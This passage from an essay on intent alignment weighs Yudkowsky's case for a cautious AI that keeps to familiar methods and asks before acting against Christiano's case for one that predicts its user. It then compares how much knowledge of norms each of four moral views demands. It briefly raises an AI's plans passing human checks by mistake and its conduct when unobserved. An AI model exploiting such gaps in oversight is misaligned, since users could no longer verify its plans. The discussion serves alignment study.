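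### Staying close to the familiar

A simpler way to handle unprecedented plans is to have the system not use them without permission. Arbital describes two techniques for this. One is to give the system examples of, say, burritos and have it draw the narrowest simple boundary around them, so that people would recognise whatever it makes next as a burrito. The other is to have it change as little else as possible. A system that kept to familiar methods would seldom face a situation that no existing norm covers.

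In the comments on that page, written before today's language models, Yudkowsky defends this approach against Christiano. He thinks a cautious system could make a burrito safely without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It should avoid unnecessary effects, report the large ones it expects, and let somebody check. It would sometimes avoid harmless things and ask needless questions, but it wouldn't need a complete account of what people count as harm.

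Christiano doubts that this is easier. He thinks a system can't carry out instructions well unless it can predict its user, and he sees little hope of defining harm without predicting what she would call harmful. The Buddhist family is an example, since a cautious system might not count moving their father as a change at all.

He also objects to how much work asking creates, because people may need help from AI systems to answer, and those systems will have questions of their own. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that answering one question well raises three more, and answering each of those raises another three. The fifth round would then have 243 questions for people to answer.

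His alternative is a system that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what she would say. He argues that most wrong predictions would do no lasting harm. A system hardly needs a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its user wouldn't give instructions that lead to her own death.

Yudkowsky mainly worries that a system searching for plans its user will approve may find one that she approves by mistake and that kills her. *User querying*, a short page on the problems of having an AI check with people, raises the same worry and adds others. The AI has to recognise which plans might be bad, and the user has to be able to tell whether they are. For example, a patient can judge a new hospital menu fairly well, but she can't say much about a treatment that works by a mechanism no doctor understands.

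Caution is a good enough reply for some jobs but not others. A funeral director's assistant loses almost nothing by keeping to hearses, chapels and ordinary refrigeration, and if it ever invents the gas, it can ask before using it. The argument from unprecedented plans therefore hardly matters for most requests. But people would build a system to cure cancer because they wanted plans that nobody had thought of. Keeping it to familiar methods would throw away much of its value, and its users couldn't reliably check the unfamiliar ones. So that system needs to know what people's norms are for, and it has to be motivated to respect them when nobody can see whether it has.

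### The difficulty under each view

Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* sets a middle standard. The system must do "as much value identification as is needed" to know roughly which outcomes its user would find acceptable, and it relies on the user's checks for the rest. The amount needed differs under each of the four views. The table extends the toy count to ten clients, leaving out purely personal matters such as the lilies. In the first row, all 60 units are common to everyone, and in the last, the system learns each client from scratch.

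| View | Units for ten clients from one community | Units for ten clients from ten communities |
|---|---|---|
| The whole of human morality, the same for everyone | 60 | 60 |
| Local norms, with each community learned separately | 60 | 600 |
| A shared layer of 40 and a local layer of 20 | 60 | 240 |
| The individual only | 600 | 600 |

The objection to intent alignment is strongest under the first view. If everyone shared the same background, understanding one client would take as much knowledge as understanding humanity. Intent alignment would still be easier, because the system would need only one motive and its principal could correct it. A developer who held this view would also expect a well-trained model to serve new communities without further work, but the tests on taboos and taarof give little reason to expect that.

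If local norms are all an interpreter needs, the difficulty of intent alignment depends mostly on who the client is. For an American office worker, developers can direct the model to norms it already knows. For someone from a small community that has published little, the model may not have learned the relevant norms, and what it has learned about other people would not help. Mistakes are more likely to insult a family than to endanger anyone, so this difficulty is less frightening but more unfair. The view also offers the least guidance to a system that can do things nobody has done before.

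If interpreting a request depends on both shared values and local norms, the first client takes as much work as under any other view, but each new community takes less than the previous view would suggest. Small communities gain the most, because a model can learn what they have in common with everyone else from the rest of the world's writing, and their few documents need only cover what is particular to them. The argument from unprecedented plans also makes most sense on this view, with shared values ruling out catastrophes and local purposes deciding the rest.

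The view that only the individual matters gives designers the shortest instruction, but taken literally, it produces the system that needs the most information from each client. That system would learn nothing about an Orthodox Jewish client from nine earlier Orthodox Jewish clients. Herd's version avoids this because his system starts with everything a language model has learned about people. Without that, each client has to supply 60 units herself. In the funeral director's case, the client has just lost her father and may have only a day to arrange the burial.
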